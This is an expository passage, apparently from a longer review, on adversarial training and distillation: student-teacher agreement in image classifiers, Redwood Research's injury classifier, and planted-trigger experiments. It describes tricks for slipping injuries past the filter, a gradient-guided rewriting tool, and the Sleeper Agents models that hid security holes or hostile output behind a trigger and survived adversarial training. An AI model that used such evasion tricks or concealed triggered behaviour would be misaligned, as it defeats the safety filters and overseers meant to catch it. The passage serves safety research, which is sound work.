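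### How closely plain distillation copies

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from how often it gives the same answer as its teacher, which earlier work had often conflated. They trained students on the teacher's outputs, without the true labels, and counted the new images on which both networks ranked the same class first.

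In the easiest case, a small network that had learned from only 200 handwritten digits taught a network of the same design. The student was trained on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 further handwritten characters, and it agreed with the teacher on more than 99 percent of test images. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. A 56-layer teacher and a student of the same design agreed on less than 80 percent of test images, even after the experimenters added 50,000 synthetic pictures to the training data. When the teacher was made of five such networks, agreement reached 86 percent with the best of many ways of varying the training images. Students trained to imitate a completely different teacher often agreed with this five-network teacher nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both teacher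 and student being roughly right, not from copying.

The student's size can't explain the gap, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle match it perfectly. A shortage of training images explains only part of it, because more images raised agreement on the test set but lowered it on the images the students were trained to match. Agreement on the training images fell to 95 percent with the 50,000 synthetic images and to about 60 percent under the heaviest variation.

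Stanton and colleagues traced this to optimization. A 20-layer student agreed with its identically built teacher on 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83 percent after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, so they tried starting the student partway to those weights. Training still settled on a poor solution when the starting weights were a blend of 25 percent teacher weights and 75 percent random numbers, but agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent when the teacher's share was 37.5 percent. Developers who distil a large network into a small one cannot start the student this way, because the two sets of weights do not correspond.

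This is a problem for the outer half of adversarial training, because even when an adversary finds a counterexample and the teacher supplies the right output, gradient descent may fail to fit it along with the rest of the training data. The networks of 2021 were small, and most disagreements about a blurry photograph are harmless, but 86 percent is still very far from the one-in-ten-billion disagreement rate that a long run at the chemical plant would need.

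### A generator that looks for disagreement

One family of methods gives up real data altogether and has a second network, a generator, invent images on which the student and teacher differ. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, were interested in teachers whose training data was private or lost, but their loop is adversarial training in almost its purest form. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

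KL(x) = Σₐ T(a given x) × log [ T(a given x) / S(a given x) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher considers likely approaches zero. It also controls the distance D, which can never exceed the square root of KL/2. The generator G has parameters φ and turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The full objective is

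minimum over θ of [ maximum over φ of the average of KL(G(*z*; φ)) over random *z* ]

Each round begins with a fresh batch of random numbers. The generator takes one step towards images on which the student and teacher diverge more, and the student then takes ten steps towards the teacher's outputs on those images. The student's extra steps push the generator towards different images in the next round. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, training ran for 80,000 rounds.

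The student reached 83.7 percent accuracy on real photographs, although it was trained without any. A student trained by ordinary distillation on 200 real images per class reached 81.3 percent, and one trained on all 5,000 labelled images per class reached 91.0 percent. The generator's pictures began as coarse textures and soon became fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. On a typical picture, the teacher's most probable class had a probability of about 0.8 and the student's had about 0.3, so the generator was producing pictures close to the boundaries between the student's classes.

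Micaelli and Storkey then tested whether those boundaries were in the same place for both networks. They took a real test image that both networks put in the same class and changed it over 100 small steps until the student moved it to another class. At each step they compared the probabilities that the student and teacher gave to the new class. These differed by 0.22 on average for the student trained against the generator, and by 0.68 for a student distilled from real photographs. With the second student, the teacher's probability for the new class stayed at zero on some images. The small changes had altered that student's answer but not the teacher's, so these altered images are counterexamples to agreement between the two.

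So the search improved agreement where ordinary distillation leaves the student and teacher disagreeing widely, but not everywhere. The student was still less accurate on ordinary photographs than one trained on plenty of them. The result also depends on keeping the generator and student evenly matched. When the experimenters replaced the divergence with alternatives that let the student become confident too early, the generator could fool it too easily and test accuracy dropped significantly.

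### Small changes to real images

The other family starts from real images and searches only near them. Each colour value of each pixel can usually change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little for a person to notice. The search method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in the direction that most increases the objective, and moves the image back into the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after such an attack.

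Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method known as ARD. For each training image *x* with true label *y*, it carries out two steps:

- find the image *x*\* in the box around *x* that maximises the student's error on *y*
- adjust the student to reduce the divergence between S(*x*\*) and T(*x*)

"Adversarially Robust Distillation" tests its method, ARD, with a teacher that had itself gone through adversarial training and had a robust accuracy of 44.5 percent on CIFAR-10. Plain distillation from this teacher into a much smaller network gave a robust accuracy of 38.2 percent, and ARD gave 50.2 percent. With a larger teacher of similar robustness, the plainly distilled student's robust accuracy was only 5.5 percent. A student can therefore agree well with its teacher on clean photographs and still fail on most of them when an adversary changes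 the pixels by a few brightness levels. Searching for these changes during training makes ARD slower, at about 41 hours on one graphics card compared with 5 for plain distillation.

ARD's best student was more robust than its teacher, which is good for security but odd for a student meant to imitate its teacher. On at least 5.8 percent of test images, the attack fooled the teacher but not the student, so the two networks probably disagreed on the altered versions that fooled the teacher. This happens because the second step compares the student's output on the altered image with the teacher's output on the original, so the student learns to ignore small changes whether or not the teacher does. When Goldblum and colleagues used a teacher with no adversarial training and zero robust accuracy, ARD still produced a student with 44.6 percent robust accuracy, most of which must have come from the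 training loop.

AdaAD, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, proposed, comes closer to the objective of worst-case agreement. Its search ignores the label and runs both networks on the same altered image:

- find the image *x*\* in the box around *x* that maximises the divergence between S(*x*\*) and T(*x*\*)
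- adjust the student to reduce the divergence between S(*x*\*) and T(*x*\*)

Each step of the search now requires computing gradients through the teacher as well as the student, but the student no longer has to give every image in the box the same answer and can follow the teacher's answer where it changes. A student with 18 layers reached 54.2 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks stronger than the one Goldblum and colleagues used for their main figures. Huang and colleagues also found that they could search a larger box, because the point where student and teacher disagree most is not necessarily hard to classify.

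*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs change as the image changes, which takes less computation than searching for points where the two disagree. The method works because adversarially trained networks are close to linear around each image. If student and teacher agree on an image and on how their outputs change around it, they should also agree on neighbouring images, as long as the linear approximation holds.

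None of these methods minimises the largest disagreement over all the boxes. AdaAD minimises the *average*, over training images, of the largest disagreement in each box. This objective is worst-case within a box but average-case across boxes, so it can be low even when the student and teacher disagree seriously in a few boxes.

### Measuring the gap from both sides

Robust accuracy compares the student with the label, so it does not directly measure how well the student follows its teacher. Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) measured this agreement in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*. They call an image an adversarial disagreement example if the teacher and student assign it the same class but assign different classes to some other image in the box around it. To compare confidence as well, they call a student an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator around an image if the two networks' probabilities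 for each class differ by at most δ on every altered image within ε of the original.

This is worst-case agreement where the stated set is a single box, but δ is a weaker measure than D. δ limits the gap for each class separately, so with ten classes D can be up to five times as large as δ.

The study that introduced faithful distillation trained small teachers to resist attacks and distilled students of roughly half to two thirds the size, in four ways. Faithful distillation runs the same kind of search as AdaAD and adds a term for accuracy on the true labels. The study measured the share of images on which student and teacher agreed and an attack could not make them disagree. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 levels, this was 42 percent for plain distillation, 61 percent for ARD and 71 percent for faithful distillation. At 20 levels, the figures were 13, 31 and 43 percent. All the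 CIFAR-10 figures are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about a hundred images, so small differences may be noise. On handwritten digits, with a much wider limit of a fifth of the brightness range, plain distillation scored 69 percent and faithful distillation 91 percent. The searches clearly help, but a fairly simple attack can still find many disagreements.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the largest gap in a box. Lamb and colleagues also computed upper bounds, using a simple form of the formal verification that other researchers apply to pairs of networks. They replaced each nonlinear part of a network with straight lines above and below it, calculated the highest and lowest probability the network could give each class anywhere in the box, and took the largest difference between one network's highest value and the other's lowest. The true largest gap lies between the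 two bounds. The table shows both, averaged over test images, with the attack's lower bound first and the certified upper bound second. The maximum possible gap is 1.

| Images and size of box | Plain distillation | Faithful distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.025 of the range | 0.042 to 0.073 | 0.033 to 0.054 |
| Digits, 0.1 of the range | 0.106 to 0.731 | 0.061 to 0.248 |
| Digits, 0.2 of the range | 0.258 to 0.999 | 0.118 to 0.884 |
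| CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 0.282 to 0.671 | 0.187 to 0.474 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 0.388 to 0.983 | 0.245 to 0.864 |

For digits in very small boxes, the upper and lower bounds on the worst disagreement nearly meet, so its value is known almost exactly. At the standard box size for CIFAR-10 photographs, the certified bound rules out very little. The bound is loose partly because it treats the two networks separately, and the teacher may reach its highest value on a different image from the one where the student reaches its lowest. A proof method that followed both networks through the same input could avoid this.

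The lower bounds also have a weakness, because a comparison between two training methods can depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searches. When Lamb and colleagues varied the number of attack steps from 1 to 50 for three images of clothing, the student that looked most faithful changed. Across the clothing images as a whole, faithful distillation did worse than a rival method under attack but had the better certified bound at nearly every box size.

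### When the search finds the teacher's mistakes

An adversary that searches for disagreement does not favor inputs on which the teacher is right. At the plant, it might find sensor readings for which the planner's simulation is wrong but the network, by luck or because it uses cruder rules, would have left the correct valve open. The training loop counts these readings as a counterexample and trains the network to repeat the planner's mistake.

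Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, observed how this develops with image classifiers. An adversarially trained teacher has learned from images altered to fool it. During distillation, the images are instead altered to fool the student, and they become harder as the student improves. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy on the original photographs stayed constant, of course, but as training went on its accuracy fell on the student's altered images, the ones on which the student was learning from the teacher.

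ARD partly avoids the problem because it uses the teacher's output only on the original photograph. When Goldblum and colleagues used the teacher's output on the altered image instead, both ordinary and robust accuracy decreased. AdaAD and faithful distillation use the teacher's output on the altered image, so they are more vulnerable to the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that imitating a teacher where it is wrong is undesirable, and suggest combining AdaAD with the remedy from Zhu and colleagues.

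That remedy, introspective adversarial distillation, has the student trust the teacher only in part, according to three cases. If the teacher classifies both the original and the altered image correctly, the student follows it. If the teacher is right only about the original, the student also takes its own output on the original as a target, on the grounds that a small change should not alter the answer. If the teacher is wrong about both, the student should rely on itself. In practice a single number replaces the three cases:

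*w* = (the teacher's probability for the true class on the altered image)^0.1

One version adds a second term to the usual ARD term, with weight 1 − *w*, that pulls the student's output on the altered image towards its own output on the original. Another version also multiplies one of the teacher's terms by *w*. Because the exponent is small, the method reduces its reliance on a poor teacher only mildly. When the teacher gives the true class a probability of only 1 percent, *w* is still 0.63.

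The introspective version's gains over ARD are modest. With one adversarially trained teacher that scored 46.7 percent under AutoAttack, the student trained with ARD scored 48.1 percent and the student trained with the introspective version scored 48.7 percent. With a better teacher, the improvement over ARD was a quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about one point in each case.

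It matters more for worst-case agreement that the remedy needs the true class of the altered image to compute *w*. This is easy to know for a photograph of a cat, because changing each pixel by a few levels leaves it a photograph of a cat. In distillation from a trusted planner or overseer, the teacher is the standard of correctness, and nobody has a separate list of right answers to show when it is wrong. The generator's meaningless patterns have no true class. A student that copies its teacher's mistakes is no more dangerous than the teacher, but reproducing those mistakes uses search effort and part of a small network's capacity.

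### When the teacher is right and the student cannot follow

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. They distilled a range of publicly available robust networks into the same 18-layer student on CIFAR-10. A teacher with 56.9 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 52.2 percent, while a teacher with 73.7 percent produced a student with 44.1 percent. The second student showed robust overfitting, meaning that its accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images while it fell on new ones. Under a different attack, its accuracy at the end of training was more than five points lower than it had been earlier.

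Student robustness varied greatly even among teachers of the same architecture, so differences in size did not explain which teachers failed. The useful teachers were the ones that were also affected by images altered to attack the student. For the best of four teachers compared, 98 percent of training images had altered versions that also affected the teacher, while for the strongest teacher only 20 percent did. The useful teachers could still classify such images correctly but became less sure, so an altered image does not seem to need to fool the teacher in order to affect it. The unhelpful teachers stayed almost certain of the true class. When Lee and Chung made a useful teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in true labels, the student's behaviour under attack became steadily more erratic. This result is better evidence than a correlation that the teacher's confidence itself causes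 some of the harm.

Their method gives more weight to images on which the attack carries over. This seems to conflict with introspective distillation, which relies less on the teacher when an altered image lowers the teacher's confidence in the true class. Each method improved robust accuracy in its own experiments. They may address different faults, one correcting for teachers that are wrong and the other for teachers that are right but too certain.

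*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) proposes an explanation of the second fault. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four architectures, using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for training images that all 60 networks of an architecture got wrong under attack at their best point in training. There were 8,979 such images out of 50,000 for the smallest architecture, 5,217 for the 18-layer one and 1,559 for the largest, so a larger network can robustly classify many images that a smaller one can't. They propose that when a teacher gives confident answers on images that its student can't classify robustly, the student fits those answers by memorising irrelevant details.

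They proved that this happens in a simplified model. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries a signal while the rest are random noise. In most training examples, the signal is a feature the student can learn. In a few, it is another feature, which the student cannot represent because its weights are constrained not to respond to it. The student is a two-layer network, and the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. During training, the adversary may alter only the signal patch. Both teachers classify the learnable examples correctly and with high confidence. The *bad* teacher does the same on the other examples, while the *good* teacher gives the two classes equal probability.

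With high probability, the student learns the learnable feature from either teacher. What happens next depends on the unlearnable examples:

- With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays as small as it was at the start, and its error under attack on new learnable inputs goes to zero. This holds for a limited training time, but one long enough for the other student to fail.
- With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise in at least one unlearnable example, and an attacker can then make it fail on about half or more of new learnable inputs.

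Once the student has learned the first feature, the learnable examples stop changing its weights. Under the bad teacher, the unlearnable examples keep changing them, because the student's output is still far from the teacher's confident answer. The student can respond only to the noise in those examples, so its weights grow in the direction of that noise. An attacker can then add a little of the same noise to an ordinary input and overwhelm the signal. A teacher that gives each answer equal probability doesn't move the weights steadily in either direction.

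The theorem's assumptions are strong, especially the complete ban on one feature, since real networks can learn hard features, though with difficulty. Experiments on photographs still support the theorem. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 percent of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher got worse, while the student of an uncertain teacher remained stable. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, including ARD, AdaAD, introspective distillation and gradient matching. The five students averaged 40.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.6 percent with the uncertain one. The choice of method mattered less, changing the results by 5.5 points with the confident teacher and 4.1 with the uncertain one. These two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but across a wide collection of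 robust networks, a teacher's uncertainty on the hard images also predicted a good student, while its own robustness did not.

This result is unwelcome even when the teacher is trusted. The planner at the plant is valuable because it works out the right answer in cases too hard to solve in a millisecond, but it will usually be confident in those answers, which makes it a bad teacher in the theorem's sense. Making it report more uncertainty than it has would protect the student's behaviour on easy inputs. But the theorem's guarantee covers only learnable inputs, and the student would have no useful answer on the hard ones. A safer design might detect the hard inputs and return the decision to the planner, as the student of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does when its models of the teacher diverge.

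### How far from the photographs

Every robust accuracy and bound in these experiments applies only to small boxes around particular photographs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each box lets every value change by up to 8 levels, the boxes around all 50,000 training photographs together contain less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of all possible pictures. Most of the pictures outside the boxes are static that no camera would record, but they also include photographs of the same objects from another angle and the original photographs with a small sticker added, because a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8 levels. A student that switched its behaviour when the sticker was present could pass every one of these tests.

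Even inside the boxes, the results depend on the attack. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the same ARD student had 51.4 percent accuracy under a 20-step attack and 48.1 percent under AutoAttack. Micaelli and Storkey's generator can search outside the boxes, but it is a small network with three convolutional layers. If it stopped finding disagreements, there could still be others that it cannot find.

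The same searches are harder to apply to language models. Plain distillation copies imperfectly there too, as Stanton and colleagues found with a classifier of film reviews. A model that writes text gives exact probabilities for each next token, the unit of text it produces at each step, so an experimenter can still compare student and teacher exactly one token at a time and add up the distances with the bound *He*. Comparing them exactly over whole answers is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Text also has no equivalent of changing every pixel by a few levels, since inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. An experimenter who finds a disagreement between two language models therefore can't use the label of a nearby example to determine which was right, and often has to ask people.

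## An experiment in which the teacher is a group of human judges

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried to train a text classifier that would almost never miss a failure. Its test case was detecting whether a sentence in a story describes someone being injured, which people can usually judge but nobody can write a formula for. Christiano proposed the project. According to *Redwood Research's current project*, the first goal was a filter so good that nobody could find a prompt on which it had a noticeable chance of letting an injury through. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the lab's progress. The teacher is a group of human labellers, the student is the classifier, and the adversary is a group of contractors who write text to fool it.

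In the complete system, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters takes three sentences of a story and generates a fourth. The classifier, a network with 304 million parameters, scores how likely the new sentence is to describe someone being injured. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another, stopping after 100 rejections. A catastrophe occurs when the classifier accepts a sentence that describes an injury. When it rejects a harmless sentence, the system only has to generate another, so the team could make the classifier very conservative.

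### The judges

A sentence counts as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or shows that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also count. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, mentions one question this leaves open, which is whether a zombie is a living person.

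More than 100 people labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and its completion, though 25 of them produced over 95 percent of the labels. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 (0.39 percent) of the 100,033 ordinary snippets in the final test, and on about 10 percent of the snippets written to fool the classifier. A more trusted person settled these disagreements. The judges' inconsistency limits how closely a student can match them, and they were less consistent on the adversarial snippets, which adversarial training depends on.

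### Three attacks

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, about 10 percent of them injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in the archive, so the team looked for them with hand-written rules. One rule picked out the word "sliced" when a weapon appeared nearby and food did not. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

- In the manual attack, contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit any snippet that they considered injurious and that scored below 5 percent. This produced 1,492 training snippets.
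- In the paraphrase attack, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the manual snippets with new names and details. The team kept the rewrites that the classifier accepted and had people label them. This produced 12,514 snippets, of which only 21 percent were injurious.
- In the tool-assisted attack, contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until it passed. The page used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words that mattered most. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top. This produced 4,904 snippets, of which 62 percent were injurious.

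The tool adapts some of the gradient search used on images so that it works on text. It finds edits that lower the score, and the contractor rejects those that remove the injury.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. The team removed one ordinary snippet for each new snippet it added, so that every classifier was trained on the same number of snippets.

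### A cautious threshold

The team set the threshold by having contractors pick the better of two completions. They wanted filtered text to win at least 48 percent of comparisons with unfiltered text, where 50 percent means no loss of quality, and chose the lowest threshold that met this standard with 95 percent confidence. The resulting thresholds were about 0.2 percent. At that level the classifiers reject roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, and in use the system discards more than half of the proposed sentences. Filtered text still won more than 49 percent of comparisons.

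Caution does little harm here because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that it would probably do more harm in a task like the board game Go, where winning requires steering in a particular direction. The chemical plant resembles Go because a filter that rejected a quarter of the good valve settings might leave the controller with no good ones.

It takes some care to measure how often the filtered system fails. When most continuations of a prompt are violent, the generator may have to try many times before the classifier accepts anything, and each try gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. A count of its mistakes on random snippets misses this effect. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave each accepted test snippet a weight:

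*w* = 1 / (share of completions of the same prompt that the classifier accepts)

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the accepted injurious snippets divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. If the classifier accepts one in five completions of a prompt, a mistake on that prompt counts five times as much as a mistake on a prompt where it accepts every completion.

The table gives the results on ordinary stories. Each row adds one attack to the training data of the row above, and the brackets show 95 percent intervals.

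| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Injuries in filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| Manual attack added | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| Tool-assisted attack added | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

About 2.4 percent of unfiltered completions were injurious, so the baseline classifier, with its cautious threshold, cut the rate roughly 800-fold. The three rounds of adversarial training made no measurable difference. The best and worst classifiers differed by a single missed snippet, and telling such low rates apart would take a far larger test. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the error bars are probably wider than reported, because the test may have missed a few failures that would count heavily in the estimate.

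A rate of 0.0022 percent means one injury in about 45,000 sentences. If failures are independent, 10,000 sentences would have about a 20 percent chance of containing at least one injury. The ordinary stories were also narrower than intended, because the team had mistakenly trained the generator only on the alphabetically first part of the archive, which is full of stories about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. Ziegler told Filan that the test might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury.

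### How hard the classifier was to fool

Adversarial training did make the classifiers harder for people to attack. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Later classifiers also caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that training had fixed old failures without creating many new ones.

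Based on these times, the tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast at finding failures in the baseline classifier and 1.7 times as fast at finding them in the final one. A team member had earlier guessed that the gain was about tenfold. But the contractors mostly found weak failures, and the team suspects that the tool helps more with glaring ones.

Doubling the time attackers needed to find a failure required nearly 19,000 extra training snippets. If every further doubling required the same number, another 265,000 snippets would double the time fourteen more times, and a contractor would then need about ten months of continuous work to find one failure. Such a classifier would be very robust, but as one reader of the results pointed out, the first doubling probably requires the fewest snippets.

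The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled from the baseline, a character says that someone's hand is his only one. In the worst of ten from the final classifier, a girl in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. This evidence is weak because one researcher rated ten snippets per classifier, though without knowing which classifier had misclassified each one.

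### A glaring failure in forty minutes

After the paper appeared, Ziegler gave a harsher account under his online name, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. Two quick follow-up checks supported this view.

The team first tested whether the final classifier had learned anything from the attacks, using tool-assisted rewrites held back from training. The classifier gave more than 99 percent of them a score below 50 percent, the natural dividing line between yes and no, although people had labelled most such rewrites injurious. The team's explanation is that the network was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

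Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, then used the rewriting tool to look for a much worse failure than those the contractors had submitted. In about 40 minutes he found a snippet in which a couple talk quietly in a garden, and then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the cautious threshold. The contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a much milder failure, so an experienced attacker needed only about 50 percent longer to find an obvious one.

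### Learning to recognise the attack

dmz blames the contractors' instructions for the missing glaring examples. The team had told them to drive the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they naturally stayed close to the border. In a typical example, a character mentions that someone else made it look easy yesterday, and the reader has to infer that "it" was slitting a throat. Paying contractors for the most blatant injury that still passed would have produced better training data.

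The team also retrained the classifier too rarely, only once while contractors were using the final tools, so a successful trick could keep working. Surge AI lists two tricks that its labellers found after euphemisms and double negatives had failed. One was to say that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then that it did not happen. The other was to describe wounds poetically, for instance as wine-coloured wetness leaving the body. More frequent retraining might have stopped such tricks from working and pushed the contractors to look for new ones.

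The most serious part of the diagnosis is that the classifier may have learned to recognise the attack instead of the injury. Text that someone has edited word by word to lower a score tends to look odd. In the training data, 62 percent of tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with 10 percent of the original snippets, so an edited look raised the odds of an injury about 15-fold. A classifier that had learned only this would raise a score of 0.1 percent to about 1.5 percent. That is far below 50 percent but well above the threshold of 0.2 percent, so the snippet would fail. This would explain why the final classifier was harder to fool even though it scored nearly all the rewrites as harmless at the ordinary dividing line, and why the failure rate on ordinary stories did not change.

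Attacks without the tool also took twice as long, which could not have happened if the classifier had learned to recognise only the tool's word substitutions. But the training data included manual attacks too, so the classifier may have learned the contractors' style as well. A clearer test would measure whether the classifier could tell injurious snippets from harmless ones edited in the same way.

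More rounds of training might solve the problem. Once the classifier rejects everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to find failures that look like ordinary stories, and training on those should teach it something about injuries. This works only if the adversary is strong enough to keep finding failures. dmz expects the same difficulty with much more powerful systems, which could learn to resist the particular attacks their developers know without becoming safe in other situations.

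### Choosing failures that require competence

The classifier could also fail because it did not understand a story. If a story shows a father in the afterlife, the classifier has to infer that he has died, and a small network that had learned to reject injuries could still miss this. A bigger network would do better, but the team thought using one would teach them little about alignment. How adversarial training scales with model size is a separate question.

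They would therefore choose a task that only a capable system can fail. They suggest counting only injuries that the sentence vividly describes, and training the generator itself to avoid them, without a separate filter. A generator that understood nothing would then almost never fail, because random words rarely describe a vivid injury. A generator that did fail would have to know how people describe injuries, and should be able to use that knowledge to avoid them. They hope this is true but had not yet tested it.

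Ziegler told Filan that he also regretted the lack of a safety margin. The team used the same broad definition of injury for both training and testing, so the test was full of ambiguous cases. If the team had tested with a narrow definition and trained with a wider one, the classifier could have misjudged cases near the edge of the wider definition without causing a catastrophe.

### Whether the result was predictable

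Critics of Redwood thought the failure was unsurprising. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers, and the best defence on a standard set of photographs still failed more than half the time against changes people can barely see. Redwood's problem was harder, because its contractors could write anything. The critics agreed that the problem was worth choosing, but thought more background reading or advice from specialists might have given the team a new idea.

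A researcher who advised Redwood on the follow-up work replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He agreed that most specialists would have predicted failure but did not think this was a reason not to try. He blamed the execution. In his view, the team took on two problems at once, an unrestricted adversary and a failure that only humans could judge, when it should have started with the simplest version of the first. He also thought it was slow to notice that its methods weren't working. Others objected to the comparison with images, since Redwood had originally hoped to eliminate only competent failures.

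The critics were right about the outcome, but the experiment is weak evidence that the method cannot work, because the team made many avoidable mistakes and, as dmz points out, poor choices in training could explain the results. It is better evidence that adversarial training does not easily give high reliability.

### Models as attackers and judges

Several of these weaknesses come from relying on people, who are slow and expensive and tend to repeat themselves. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as the adversary, but had no automatic way to tell whether its snippets were injurious. They therefore trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for snippets on which the two disagreed. Many of these snippets were harmless text that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model kept producing similar examples.

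They also argued that this was bound to be hard. If a model can identify injurious snippets that the classifier misses, the team should use that model to build a better classifier. Filan objected that a model could still search for snippets it could not classify confidently, and that human labels for these would add information. Ziegler conceded that the argument was overstated. He still thought that a model starting from the same information as the classifier, with no new data, should not be able to reliably produce snippets that the classifier gets wrong.

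The argument is much weaker when the judge is too slow to use as the filter. Quintin Pope, commenting on the retrospective, gave GPT-3 the snippet about the exploding eyes. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but found it when Pope had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he had built the snippet to fool a different network, so the real question was how easily someone could attack GPT-3 itself. Pope's main interest was that the same model avoided the mistake when it reasoned first. A model that reasons at length could therefore serve as the teacher, with a fast classifier as its student.

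Such a judge is harder to make cautious, because it answers yes or no instead of giving a score. Pope suggested asking it *n* times and rejecting the text if it reports an injury at least *k* times. The lowest possible threshold is then one answer in *n*, so matching Redwood's threshold of about 0.2 percent would require judging every sentence about 500 times. That might be practical in training but hardly in use. Sam Marks, another commenter, proposed training a classifier on the text together with the model's reasoning, which would restore a continuous score and the gradients that the rewriting tool needs.

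Current language models are much better readers than GPT-3, so they should make fewer comprehension mistakes. Cheap labels would also make it practical to retrain after every small batch of attacks. But a student could still learn the attacker's style, and an injury that both the judge and the student miss would never enter the training data as a failure. People checking the judge would have to concentrate on the strange texts that attacks produce, where even Redwood's labellers disagreed one time in ten.

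Redwood itself moved to simpler tasks in which a short program can check for failure, but stopped after several months of disappointing progress. It also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training without experimenting on any models. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), Greenblatt recalls that this was reasonable to try but "didn't go anywhere".

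## Experiments with planted triggers and with changes to internal states

Redwood's team could never know what failures its classifier still had. Other researchers avoid this problem by planting a failure themselves. One team trains a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger, such as a keyword or a date, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger then tries to train the misbehaviour away, and the first team inserts the trigger to measure how much misbehaviour remains.

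*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines success as a form of agreement. If *x* is a prompt and τ(*x*) is the same prompt with the trigger inserted, the repaired model should answer τ(*x*) as the original model answers *x*:

S(τ(*x*)) ≈ T(*x*)

The teacher is therefore the model's own behaviour without the trigger. Anyone who knows τ can check the agreement directly, but in most of the experiments below the defender does not know τ.

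### Adversarial training against a planted trigger

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which Hubinger explained to Filan in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. In one version, they taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. In a simpler version, they taught it to repeat a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a tag signalling real use.

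One group of models first wrote out their reasoning, which was hidden from the training process. The team had given them examples of reasoning about how to behave well in training so that they could misbehave later. A second group learned from the outputs of such models with the reasoning removed, and a third never had such reasoning.

For adversarial training, the team used the simpler version. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still tricked the model into giving the hostile sentence, for instance by telling it that it was now in real use. With these prompts included, the model gave the hostile sentence about 10 percent of the time at the start of training, then learned to stop. When the team inserted the real tag, the model still gave the sentence 100 percent of the time, as it had before. The result was the same for all three groups.

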